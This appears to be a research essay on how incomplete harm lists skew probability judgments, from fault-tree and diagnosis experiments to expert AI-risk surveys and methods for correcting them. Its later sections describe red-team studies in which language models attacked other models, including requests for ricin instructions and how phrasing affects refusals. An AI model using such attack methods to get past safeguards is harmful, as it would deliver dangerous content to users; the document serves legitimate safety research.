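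The wording of a risk form could have a similar effect. "Will our next serious incident be of an unlisted kind?" suggests two outcomes, while "Which of these 13 lines will our next serious incident fall under?" suggests 13. If people respond to these questions as they did to the job question, they will give the catch-all a higher estimate on the first form, even when both forms list the same harms.

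### Physicians and auditors

Redelmeier and colleagues tested incomplete lists on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. All of them read about a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen, and were told that she had only one condition. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

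Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50 percent, while those who saw the longer list gave the same possibilities a total of 69 percent. The short-list group gave gastroenteritis 31 percent, almost twice the other group's 16 percent.

The doctors left much less probability out of the catch-all than the students did with the car tree. They may have been better at supplying the missing diagnoses, or the short list's large catch-all may have prompted them to try. A tendency to give every line an equal share could explain these figures by itself, though not the car results. The catch-all is one of three lines on the short list, and the same possibilities fill four of six lines on the long one, so a pull toward equal shares of w = 0.57 would produce the whole 19-point difference. Redelmeier and colleagues instead attribute the difference to memory and attention,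 and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Naming more possibilities also affected a medical decision. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether to order a head scan for a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. One version of the case said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other also named four more serious possibilities, such as an infection inside the skull. Twenty percent of students recommended a scan after reading the short version, compared with 32 percent after reading the long one.

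This is better evidence for an effect on decisions than the bet about share prices, because the case resembles a choice that doctors face. But the students may have taken the longer list as advice from whoever wrote the case, and ordering a scan isn't obviously a mistake if a teacher has mentioned a brain infection.

*Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) extended the research to experienced staff at large international accounting firms, who read about an audit client and judged the likelihood of various events. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled its judged likelihood. The details of the task also affected the results, so the size of the increase may differ elsewhere.

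### Searching for a lost hunter

Search and rescue planners divide the search area into segments and estimate the probability that the missing person is in each one. They also estimate a catch-all probability, called the "rest of the world", that the person is outside the search area. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference. All were trained in this method, and they had planned about 26 searches on average.

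Each man saw a map and heard about a fictional deer hunter missing in Nova Scotia. He estimated the chances that the hunter was inside the search area and outside it. Half the planners then judged five segments of the search area one by one, and the other half judged five ways the hunter might have left it. Afterwards, everyone estimated the two overall chances again.

The average estimate for the rest of the world rose from 19 to 22 percent among planners who considered the ways out and fell from 16 to 14 percent among those who considered the segments. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 men raised their estimate for the possibility they had just examined in detail. Experience did not protect against the effect, which appeared in eight of the 16 more experienced planners and three of the 16 less experienced ones, though that gap could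 easily be chance.

The planners' separate estimates for the five ways out added up to 72 percent on average, nearly four times their original overall estimate of 19 percent. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total than they had given the whole. When Hill asked for the overall chance again, most of that increase disappeared. The planners may have wanted to stay consistent with their first answers, or they may have noticed that 72 percent was far too high. The hunter was fictional, so there is no correct figure to compare that total with.

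Even a small shift in the catch-all can affect a search. Planners update their estimates with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. If searchers cover the whole area without finding the hunter, then

new P(outside) = P(outside) / (1 − d × P(inside)),

where d is the chance that they would have found him if he had been there. Suppose that d is 0.8. A planner who started with 14 percent for the rest of the world now has 45 percent, and one who started with 22 percent has 59. One planner still thinks the hunter is probably in the search area, and the other would start looking elsewhere. Hill says that the most common reason for long delays in finding people is that they have left the area and planners have not extended the search soon enough.

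An estimate that is too high can also cause problems. Searchers often walk past people without seeing them, so planners who assign too much probability to the rest of the world might leave the right area too early.

The same reasoning applies when a red team finds nothing in its named categories. If the test was able to detect the named harms, they are now less likely, and any incident that does occur is more likely to be a kind the list omitted. A reader who initially assigned almost no probability to the catch-all category will be slow to reach that conclusion.

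### When unpacking fails or backfires

The effect of a list depends a good deal on what the experimenter changes. Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the amount of detail in the car tree. Adding more causes under the existing branches had only small effects, but presenting one branch as two made it seem more important.

The reversals that Hadjichristidis and colleagues and Redden and Frederick found fit this pattern, because people judged a single event whose description included the details. In the car and diagnosis experiments, each named cause had its own line and number. There, causes reliably get a larger total when people judge them separately, and the example of Hill's planners shows that this total can be very unrealistic.

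Studies of how people divide choices among categories have had mixed results too. In one experiment that Ding and Feldman describe, people tended to spread their choices of sweets across the bowls the experimenters had grouped them into. A later team found no such effect in adults or children, but Feldman and another colleague replicated it. The failures to find an effect don't seem to justify dismissing partition dependence, but they make it unwise to assume that every change to a list will shift every judgment.

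### From car trees to AI harm lists

None of these experiments used an AI red-team report. Their main strength is that the researchers randomly assigned people to a list or wording and kept the facts of the case the same, so differences between the groups are due to the presentation. Comparing readers of two real AI taxonomies would be much less informative, because the taxonomies would differ in evidence, authors and definitions as well as length.

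The experiments with shortened lists also give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. The two groups of students gave the catch-all 30 and 37 percent of the consistent answer, the mechanics gave it 49 percent, and the Stanford doctors gave it 72 percent. Suppose that readers with a full list of AI harms would assign a third of the risk to the harms that a shorter list omits. If readers of the shorter list behaved like the people in these experiments, they would assign those harms between 10 and 24 percent of the risk. This range is extrapolated from judgments about cars and stomach pains, and there are reasons to expect both larger and smaller effects for AI harms.

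Most readers know less about AI failures than students know about cars, and knowledge seems to reduce the tendency to underestimate omitted failures. All the shortened lists included a line for everything else, and people had to give a number for it. Many AI test reports have no such line, so their readers may never consider how much was left out. On the other hand, Fischhoff and colleagues removed branches that accounted for 39 and 53 percent of the judged failures. An AI taxonomy that omits only rare or minor harms would leave less to underestimate.

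The students and doctors also had a different task, which was to divide 100 percent among causes of something that had already happened. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system mainly needs to know how likely serious harm is, and several kinds of harm can occur at once. The closest evidence is the second car study, in which shortening the tree lowered people's estimates of the chance that any failure would occur.

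Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving two groups the same red-team results for six harms and telling only one group about six other harms that were not tested. Both groups would then estimate the total chance of serious harm and how much of it comes from anything other than the six tested harms. Neither group should see results for the six additional harms, because otherwise one group would have more evidence as well as a longer list.

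## Expert probabilities for AI risks and ways to correct their questions

Experts regularly estimate the probabilities of AI risks, but question writers seldom include a catch-all for risks they don't name. Some ask for one overall probability, which includes the unnamed risks but doesn't show how much they contribute. Others ask only about named risks, one at a time. The few explicit catch-alls come from forecasts of global catastrophe in general, where "other" mostly means causes other than AI.

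### Three wordings of an extinction question

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered. Each respondent saw at most one of the survey's three questions about extinction.

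| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it should not get a higher probability than AI advances in general. But its mean probability was 3.2 points higher, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Loss of control also had the higher mean in 2022 (20.5 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for AI advances in general).

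Support theory could explain this, because naming a mechanism may bring evidence to mind that the phrase "future AI advances" does not. But the wordings also differ in other ways. One specifies "advanced" systems, and some respondents may have taken the inability to control them as given and estimated only what would follow. The 100-year limit should, if anything, lower the answer, and the mean was 1.8 points lower with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

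None of these questions had a catch-all category. The phrase "future AI advances" covers every route to extinction, including ones nobody has thought of, but respondents did not have to say how much of their estimate came from those unforeseen routes.

Grace and colleagues also asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run impacts on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9 percent. This is odd, because the category includes extinction and the assumption should, if anything, make extinction by AI more likely.

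A tendency to divide probability equally among the outcomes a question presents would produce such a gap. A question about extinction alone suggests two outcomes, so respondents would start from 1/2, whereas they would start from 1/5 for one of five options. However, some respondents may not regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, which could also explain the gap. The median was 5 percent here too, so the typical answer hardly changed.

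Comparing separate surveys reveals even less about the effect of wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the question about future AI advances. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers did. Their question also had an added parenthesis that included the word "unimpeded". The two medians alone can't show how much each difference contributed.

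### A list of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds of questions about the 24 risk subdomains in the AI Risk Repository. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant something like more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years.

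Assuming no additional safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. They gave the highest average probability, 21.5 percent, to dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or develop weapons.

The list of 24 risks had no entry for other risks, so the experts gave no probability for anything outside it. Saeri and colleagues chose this taxonomy partly because its designers meant it to be "collectively exhaustive", but concede that their categories may omit some outcomes and that not every catastrophic scenario fits into them. An entry for other risks would have shown whether the experts thought the list was complete.

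Readers can't work out the missing figure by subtraction either, because the experts never estimated a total. The 24 probabilities add up to more than 200 percent. They can exceed 100 percent because several catastrophes can happen in five years, and an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 89 percent if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5 percent if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not assess this joint probability, but they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated.

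The five severity levels are also a partition, with an equal share of 20 percent each. Under the mixing formula p = w/n + (1 − w)q, a fairly mild pull toward equal shares (w = 0.25) would put the catastrophic level at 5 percent or more for every risk, even for an expert who thought catastrophe impossible. All 24 risks did stay at 5 percent or more, even when the experts assumed cost-effective safeguards. This doesn't show that a pull toward equal shares kept the estimates that high, but such a pull inflates small probabilities the most, and those are the ones that matter here.

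The same survey shows how a rubric can make a named harm hard to rate. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of the 10 areas of harm in the severity rubric covered harm to an AI system. The instructions were to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which experts found difficult. The risk received low ratings, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude that the experts considered it unimportant.

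### Forecasts of global catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts in particular risks and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, both from any cause and from particular causes.

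The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk from any cause by 2100 was 9.05 percent. Their medians for AI (2.13), nuclear war (4), engineered and natural pathogens (1.8 together) and other natural disasters (0.05) add up to 7.98 percent. That leaves about 1.1 points, or 12 percent of the total, for everything else. This remainder is very rough because medians from different questions need not add up and the pathogen figures come from a separate survey. No forecaster had to judge whether the remainder was reasonable.

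The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions from the tournament. Somebody had thought to ask each of those questions, so the results can't show how well either group judges risks that nobody has listed.

The institute's expert panel gives a larger remainder because it names only one cause, AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI, assuming rapid AI progress. When the institute calculated AI's share for each expert separately, the median was 67 percent, which leaves a third for nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes outside AI.

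Some panellists objected to separating AI from non-AI causes, arguing that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw the non-AI causes as substantial risks of their own. Russo and Kolzow found the same ambiguity in fault trees, where people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The medians were 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public. These figures include unforeseen kinds of AI harm but do not separate them from familiar ones.

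*Ragnarök Question Series*, a set of questions by the user Tamay (2021) on the forecasting website Metaculus, includes an explicit catch-all, "other risks". If a global catastrophe occurs, 33 forecasters gave a 20.6 percent chance that the cause will fall in this category. The series names AI as a separate cause, along with others such as nuclear war and climate change, so the risks in the catch-all are mostly not AI harms.

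In one undated set of forecasts from the series, the probabilities were 34 percent for AI, 30 for nuclear war, 27 for biotechnology, 21 for other risks, 11 for natural pandemics, 6 for climate change and 3 for nanotechnology. They add up to 132 percent. Part of the excess probably comes from judging each cause separately, though a catastrophe can also have two causes, and different people may have answered different questions. If all the forecasts were scaled down to total 100 percent, "other risks" would fall from 21 percent to 16.

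The philosopher Toby Ord went further in *The Precipice* (2020) and estimated unforeseen human-made risks separately. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at 1 in 6 over the next century. He estimated the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from unforeseen human-made causes at 1 in 30, which is about a fifth of the total and the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics. He gave a separate estimate of 1 in 50 for "other" human-made risks.

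That is close to the Metaculus figure, but Ord's estimate leaves out lesser risks that people already know about and could include risks from technologies unrelated to AI. Ord also warned that any of the estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for unforeseen risks. Still, Ord had to choose a number for unforeseen risks, which most elicitations of AI risk do not require.

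### Turning benchmark scores into risk estimates

Researchers at SaferAI have tried to connect benchmark scores to real damage by asking experts to estimate the missing probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, describes a crime group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now tries to develop and install malware. Cybersecurity experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its language model could solve.

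Murray and colleagues told the experts to assume a 25 percent chance of success without a model. Their estimates rose to 30–35 percent for the models of early 2025 and to 40–65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The questions had no catch-all because each covered success or failure at one step of one kind of attack.

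Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the approach to whole scenarios by estimating how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage it does. Their kinds of attacker, target and attack could be combined in 560 ways, but they modelled only a small selection, chosen for plausibility, historical precedent and how much AI would help. They acknowledge that this favours familiar scenarios, but argue that new ones probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

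Models of this kind normally have a place for omitted routes. If an attacker can succeed in several independent ways,

P(success) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …,

where each p is the chance of success by a known route and the leak is the chance of success by a route missing from the model. With known routes at 0.20 and 0.10 and no leak, the total is 0.28. A leak of 0.10 would raise it to 0.35. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, while stating that they do not claim to have included every route. The catch-all therefore has a probability of exactly zero in the calculation, although nobody involved believes that figure.

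They also warn against splitting steps too finely. An expert judging whether attackers will get into a system can draw on a general sense of how often attackers succeed. If the step is split into a list of specific routes, the estimate leaves out any route not on the list. They prefer to keep a step whole when there are good data for it.

### What nobody varied

None of these surveys, panels and forecasts showed a randomly chosen group of experts a longer list of AI harms than the other experts saw, so they can't show directly how much naming some harms changes an expert's estimate of the unnamed ones.

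The closest evidence is a small experiment within the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave examples of what that includes. One randomly chosen group saw an extra example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. Across 1,329 respondents, answers did not differ reliably between the two versions (p = 0.56). This is weak evidence about harm lists, because the examples were kinds of research and respondents rated a priority instead of a probability. It does suggest that adding one item to a list won't always change expert opinion.

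### Asking before showing the list

The easiest corrections change the order of the questions. An organiser can define serious harm and then ask each expert, working alone, to list every kind of AI harm they can think of. The organiser merges these lists with the official taxonomy, removes duplicates and adds a catch-all category. The experts see the merged list only when they are ready to give probabilities.

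The evidence for having experts write a private list of harms before they read a taxonomy is mostly indirect. Research on part-list cueing and Russo and Kolzow's results on availability both suggest that experts will think of more harms then than afterwards. But in an experiment by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, memorising examples beforehand hardly changed students' estimates, so a private list may have little effect unless the question also includes the harms on it.

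The organiser can also ask for the total before the parts. Experts first estimate the chance of any serious AI incident next year without seeing a list of causes, because the shortened car tree lowered people's estimates that the car would fail at all. Then they divide 100 percent among the possible causes of the first such incident, including the catch-all. Asking about the first incident makes the categories mutually exclusive, so their shares can add up to 100 percent. If the total is 20 percent and experts assign 30 percent to the catch-all, there is a 6 percent chance that a serious incident will happen next year and that the first one will be of an omitted kind.

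The order matters because separate estimates can add up to far more than a single estimate of the total, as they did for Hill's search planners. Asking for the total first at least lets readers see the difference.

The AI Impacts survey may show a similar effect. Some researchers were asked directly when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others first estimated automation dates for four occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and then for all occupations, which they put at 2116. Grace and colleagues mention thinking through examples as one possible reason for the gap, but the two questions also differed in their definitions and instructions.

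Because of subadditivity, a total may be too low even if experts give it first, or the sum of the parts may be too high. If the two disagree, the experts should see both numbers and explain which one they would change.

### Unpacking the catch-all without overcorrecting

An organiser can unpack the catch-all by replacing "any other harm" with several typical and varied examples, followed by "or anything else". The Stanford doctors' answers suggest that this works best when each example has its own line, as the extra diagnoses did in that study. For an AI system, the new lines might be wrong drug doses, deleted databases and harm to a user by another person. The list still needs a catch-all at the end, since even a much longer list will omit something.

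Overcorrection happens when the extra detail raises the estimates too far. Suppose four categories cover every possible cause of the next incident, and an expert considers each as a separate yes-or-no question. Each answer then starts from 1/2. With a weak pull of w = 0.1, each category gains 0.05, and the four answers add up to

4 × 0.05 + 0.9 = 1.1.

If the organiser unpacks every category into three parts, the 12 answers add up to

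12 × 0.05 + 0.9 = 1.5.

The expert's probabilities for mutually exclusive causes now add up to 150 percent, even though the expert has learned nothing new. The physicians who judged separate spans of survival also gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent.

If the answers total 1.5, dividing each by 1.5 makes them sum to 1 but leaves them biased toward equal shares. A category that should get 0.10 ends up with 0.16, and one that should get 0.30 ends up with 0.28. Leaving the catch-all category whole can make its estimate too low, but splitting only that category into specific harms can make its estimate too high, because it then gets several starting shares while each named harm gets one.

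It seems safer to describe the named harms and the catch-all in similar detail, ask experts to divide 100 points among them, and check the result against the total they gave first. None of this applies to risks that can occur together, because their probabilities can add up to more than one, as in the Delphi study. Scaling them down would create an error.

### Correcting with two lists

Another approach is to use two lists and estimate the bias from the difference between the answers. Suppose experts give the catch-all 0.30 when it is one of four categories. A second, randomly chosen group sees the three named categories split into seven, which makes eight in all, and gives the unchanged catch-all 0.25. Using the formula for a pull toward equal shares,

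0.30 = w/4 + (1 − w)q

0.25 = w/8 + (1 − w)q.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.05 = w/8, so w = 0.4. Putting that into the first line gives 0.30 = 0.10 + 0.6q, so q = 1/3. The corrected probability is higher than either answer because both lists pulled the catch-all's probability toward a share smaller than 1/3.

The calculation assumes that w and q stay the same when the list changes. But splitting "fraud" into romance scams, fake invoices and cloned voices may remind experts of more fraud, which would lower q for the catch-all. The same two answers would fit a weaker pull of w = 0.2 if q fell from 0.31 on the short list to 0.28 on the long one, and the corrected value of 1/3 would then be too high.

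The organiser can test the assumption by giving a third group a list with 16 categories and the same catch-all. The formula predicts an average of 0.4/16 + 0.2 = 0.225. If the group's average is far from that, w or q has changed and the organiser shouldn't trust the correction.

Small errors in the answers can also change q a great deal. If the second group had said 0.20 instead of 0.25, w would be 0.8 and q would be 0.50. Experts often round to the nearest five percentage points, so one person's answers are far too coarse for this method. It needs averages from fairly large groups, and it should give a range for q instead of a single figure.

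Asking the same people to answer under both lists would require fewer experts, but their second answers may simply repeat or adjust their first. Using a separate group for each list avoids this carryover. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* treats it as a bias to estimate and correct alongside partition dependence.

### Interior additivity

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* offers a way to cancel the pull without estimating it from two lists. The idea is to measure a category by how much it adds to another one. If every question is a plain yes-or-no question, each answer contains the same w/2, which disappears when one answer is subtracted from another:

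p(A or B) − p(A) = (1 − w) × q(B).

Interior additivity means, roughly, that such differences are consistent with one another, so that B adds the same amount whichever category it joins.

Take an expert with w = 0.4 who, without any pull, would give fraud 0.30, self-harm 0.20, privacy leaks 0.17 and the catch-all 0.33 as the cause of the next incident. The formula predicts these answers:

| Will the next incident be… | Judged probability |
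|---|---|
| fraud? | 0.38 |
| self-harm? | 0.32 |
| fraud or self-harm? | 0.50 |
| fraud or a privacy leak? | 0.48 |
| fraud or anything not on the list? | 0.58 |

Adding the catch-all to fraud raises the answer by 0.20, adding self-harm raises it by 0.12, and adding privacy leaks raises it by 0.10. Adding fraud to self-harm raises the answer by 0.18. These four differences total 0.60, which is 1 − w, and dividing the catch-all's 0.20 by 0.60 recovers its probability of 0.33. A direct yes-or-no question about the catch-all would have produced 0.40.

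Clemen and Ulu report experiments that support their model, and they give preliminary evidence that a method based on interior additivity reduces partition dependence. Their work concerns continuous variables, such as a price or a temperature, where the method may well suit people better than it would for lists of harms. "Below 20 degrees" and "below 25 degrees" both suggest two outcomes, but "fraud or self-harm" might suggest three (fraud, self-harm and neither). That would change the starting share, so it would no longer cancel out in the subtraction. Someone would have to test the method on harm lists before relying on it.

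### Combining experts who use different lists

Experts who write their own lists will divide the possibilities differently. Their catch-all categories will then cover different possibilities, so averaging the probabilities for those categories doesn't work. Bordley's *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* is about this problem.

Suppose Ana gives fraud 0.5, self-harm 0.2 and everything else 0.3. Ben gives fraud 0.5, privacy leaks 0.2 and everything else 0.3. Both catch-alls are 0.3, but Ana's includes privacy leaks and Ben's includes self-harm. To combine their estimates, an organiser first writes a list fine enough for both, with fraud, self-harm, privacy leaks and anything neither of them named. If Ana accepts Ben's figure for privacy leaks and Ben accepts Ana's for self-harm, only

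1 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1

remains for harms that neither of them named. Reporting the average of 0.3 as the risk from unlisted harms would triple it.

The organiser should correct each expert's answers before merging their lists. The two experts each used three categories, so if both have a pull of w = 0.4, each of their probabilities includes 0.4/3 that reflects only the length of the list. Correcting for this raises fraud from 0.50 to 0.61 and lowers self-harm and privacy leaks from 0.20 to 0.11 each. The share for harms that neither expert named then rises from 0.10 to 0.17. If the organiser merges the lists first, the formula treats the result as one four-category answer and subtracts 0.4/4 instead of 0.4/3.

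Real experts will rarely agree as neatly as Ana and Ben. If Ben had given privacy leaks 0.4, that alone would exceed the 0.3 Ana left for everything outside fraud and self-harm. The organiser would then have to ask both to judge the combined list, which is usually worth doing anyway. Two experts can also overlook the same harm, and combining their lists will not reveal it.

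## What red-teamers find when instructions name the harm

A list of harms can also change what testers find, before anyone estimates a probability. Red-team exercises usually start from written instructions, which may name one harm, define several or leave the choice to the tester. Feffer and colleagues compared different instructions directly, but used language models instead of people as the attackers.

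The study began with a review of 228 earlier works, of which 38 were exercises with human red-teamers and 190 were automated methods. Instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some didn't define harm, while others set out several categories with criteria for each. Of the 26 human exercises that the review sorts by target, 21 aimed at specific categories of harm and five were open-ended, so naming harms is normal practice. Some published reports leave out the instructions, so readers can't tell what the testers were looking for.

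### Naming a harm more precisely

For their experiment, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each set for three domains of harm and three levels of detail. The lowest level named only a domain, such as physical harm. The middle level named a narrower harm within it, such as loss of life. The highest level added a specific request, such as one for instructions on making the poison ricin.

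This produced 45 instruction sets. The same language model read each set and made 100 attempts against each of five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave valid results. A different model scored every response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Domain of harm | Domain only | Narrower harm | Narrower harm and a specific request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
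| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| *All three* | *18.3%* | *16.1%* | *17.3%* |

Overall, attack success was highest when the instructions named only the domain and lowest at the middle level of detail, but the gap was just 2.2 percentage points. More detail lowered success for autonomy and physical harm, while the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm.

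The effect also varied between models. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent with the broadest instructions to 5.1 and 5.3 percent with the narrower ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm outright triggered refusals. A developer who tested it only with the narrower instructions could easily conclude that the model was much safer against physical harm in general than it was. On Mistral-Small, the narrower instructions raised the success rate from 11.5 percent to 15.0 and 15.7 percent.

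Each level changed the subject as well as the precision, so precision alone doesn't explain these differences. In the autonomy domain, the lowest level was about people losing control over their decisions, the middle one was about copyright, and the highest added a request for a long passage from a novel. Copyright may be harder or easier to attack than other threats to autonomy. Because the experiment used only one narrower harm per domain, it can't separate the effect of precision from the effect of the particular harm named.

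There were also only 15 instruction sets at each level. The statistical model allows for differences between domains, templates and target models, but not between individual instruction sets, so the margins of error are probably too narrow.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. Changing the harm domain typically multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and changing the target model multiplied them by 1.31. An attack with a 17 percent chance of success would rise to about 20 percent with the first change or 21 percent with the second. The comparison depends on which models are included, because adding a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target widened the spread between models enough to raise the model factor to about 5.7.

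### Definitions and examples

Attacks succeeded 15.1 percent of the time when instructions were based on templates that defined the harm, and 18.7 percent of the time otherwise. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition limits the search and may trigger refusals. This would be a direct drawback of naming harms carefully, but the evidence for it is weak.

The main problem is that the researchers did not assign definitions at random. Only the templates from Meta and the AI Security Institute included definitions, and those templates differed from the others in many other ways. Meta's, for example, told people to avoid clearly offensive wording and to keep messages under 30 words.

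The published averages show how much a single template could matter. The two templates with examples of harmful behaviour, from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, averaged 21.7 percent. The two with definitions, from Meta and the AI Security Institute, averaged 15.1. Since the AI Security Institute's template is in both pairs, it cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other:

(2 × 21.7) − (2 × 15.1) = 13.2.

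If each template had about the same number of valid attempts, attempts using Anthropic's template succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those using Meta's. Any difference between the two templates could produce much of the apparent effect of definitions or examples.

The model that rewrote the templates received a definition of the harm every time, even for the instructions "without definitions", and some of its versions of KAIST's template repeated that definition almost word for word. For physical harm, the success rate was no lower with definitions (13.8 percent) than without (13.3 percent).

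Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a frontier model writing the instructions and attacks. Attack success was again lower when the template included definitions, but the difference was statistically reliable only when the analysis did not adjust separately for the template. Without that adjustment, it is even harder to separate the effect of definitions from the effect of everything else in a template.

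### Counting successes and counting kinds of harm

Even a well-measured success rate would not show how many omitted harms the testers found. Suppose one team is told to look only for fraud and succeeds in 18 of 100 attempts. Another team's instructions name no harm, and it succeeds in 15 of 100, with five successes each for fraud, self-harm and privacy leaks. The first team has the higher success rate but has found only one kind of harm, while the second has found three.

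Feffer and colleagues did not sort the successful attacks by kind of harm, and their appendices contain no count of harms outside the named domain. The appendices list some of the attacking model's opening attempts, and several did not follow the instructions. The attempts also covered phishing and making illegal drugs when the named harm was copyright, and false identity documents when it was physical harm. One attempt only requested an explanation of climate change.

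The judge scored whether a response broke ethical, legal or safety guidelines and did what the attempt asked, regardless of whether it involved the named harm. A successful request about drugs would therefore count as a success for the copyright instructions. The published rates may include many successes involving harms the instructions didn't name, but the number is unknown. Feffer and colleagues offer the attempts and responses to researchers on request, so researchers could count these successes by sorting them by harm, without running new attacks.

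That count would still describe language models, whereas the five original templates were for people, who may get tired, lose interest or forget possibilities after reading a list. A model reading the same text may stray for different reasons, such as misunderstanding the task. To find out how naming a harm affects human red-teamers, researchers would have to randomly assign people different instructions, then grade all the results against a longer list than any participant had seen.

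### Free choice and detailed instructions

The best argument for detailed instructions, and the rationale for Google DeepMind's *STAR* exercise, is that red-teamers who choose their own targets keep returning to familiar or easy harms. Weidinger and colleagues add that attacks reflect the attackers' own experience, so a team of similar people may overlook harms to people unlike them.

Weidinger and colleagues told red-teamers which rule to break and sometimes which group to target. Their instructions could also set how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate, and could require red-teamers to pick a topic before starting. This worked well for the groups they named, with attacks spread evenly across combinations of race and gender, except for a few groups for which the organisers could not recruit enough people.

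It is less certain that *STAR* also covered a wider range of harms. Weidinger and colleagues looked at a plot and judged that its dialogues clustered less than those from two earlier exercises, one that Anthropic ran with crowdworkers and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The table uses their counts of dialogues by topic, with some related topics combined.

| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | *STAR* | Conversations flagged by users |
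|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and help with malicious acts | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Gender and racial bias | 6% | 3% | 42% | 4% |
| Passwords and personal data | 3% | 25% | under 1% | 3% |
| Mathematics | under 1% | 9% | under 1% | 2% |
| Advice, software and image analysis | 1% | 1% | 1% | 44% |

By this measure, *STAR* was no broader than the others. Its three largest of 20 topics made up 56 percent of the dialogues, compared with 52 percent for Anthropic and 43 percent for DEF CON. This was partly deliberate, because Weidinger and colleagues concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes. A topic can also contain many different attacks, which may be what the plot shows. But the counts suggest detailed instructions mainly moved the testers' attention to the harms the organisers had chosen.

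The earlier exercises gave people more freedom, though neither is a clean test. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to make the AI "behave badly" and suggested four kinds of topic, adding "please make up your own!" One suggestion was to ask for help with something illegal, such as robbing a bank, and over a third of the dialogues were about crime or other malicious acts. Crime is an obvious choice anyway, so this doesn't prove that the example influenced anyone. But because the instructions suggested topics, even this open-ended exercise can't show what people look for when nobody has named a harm.

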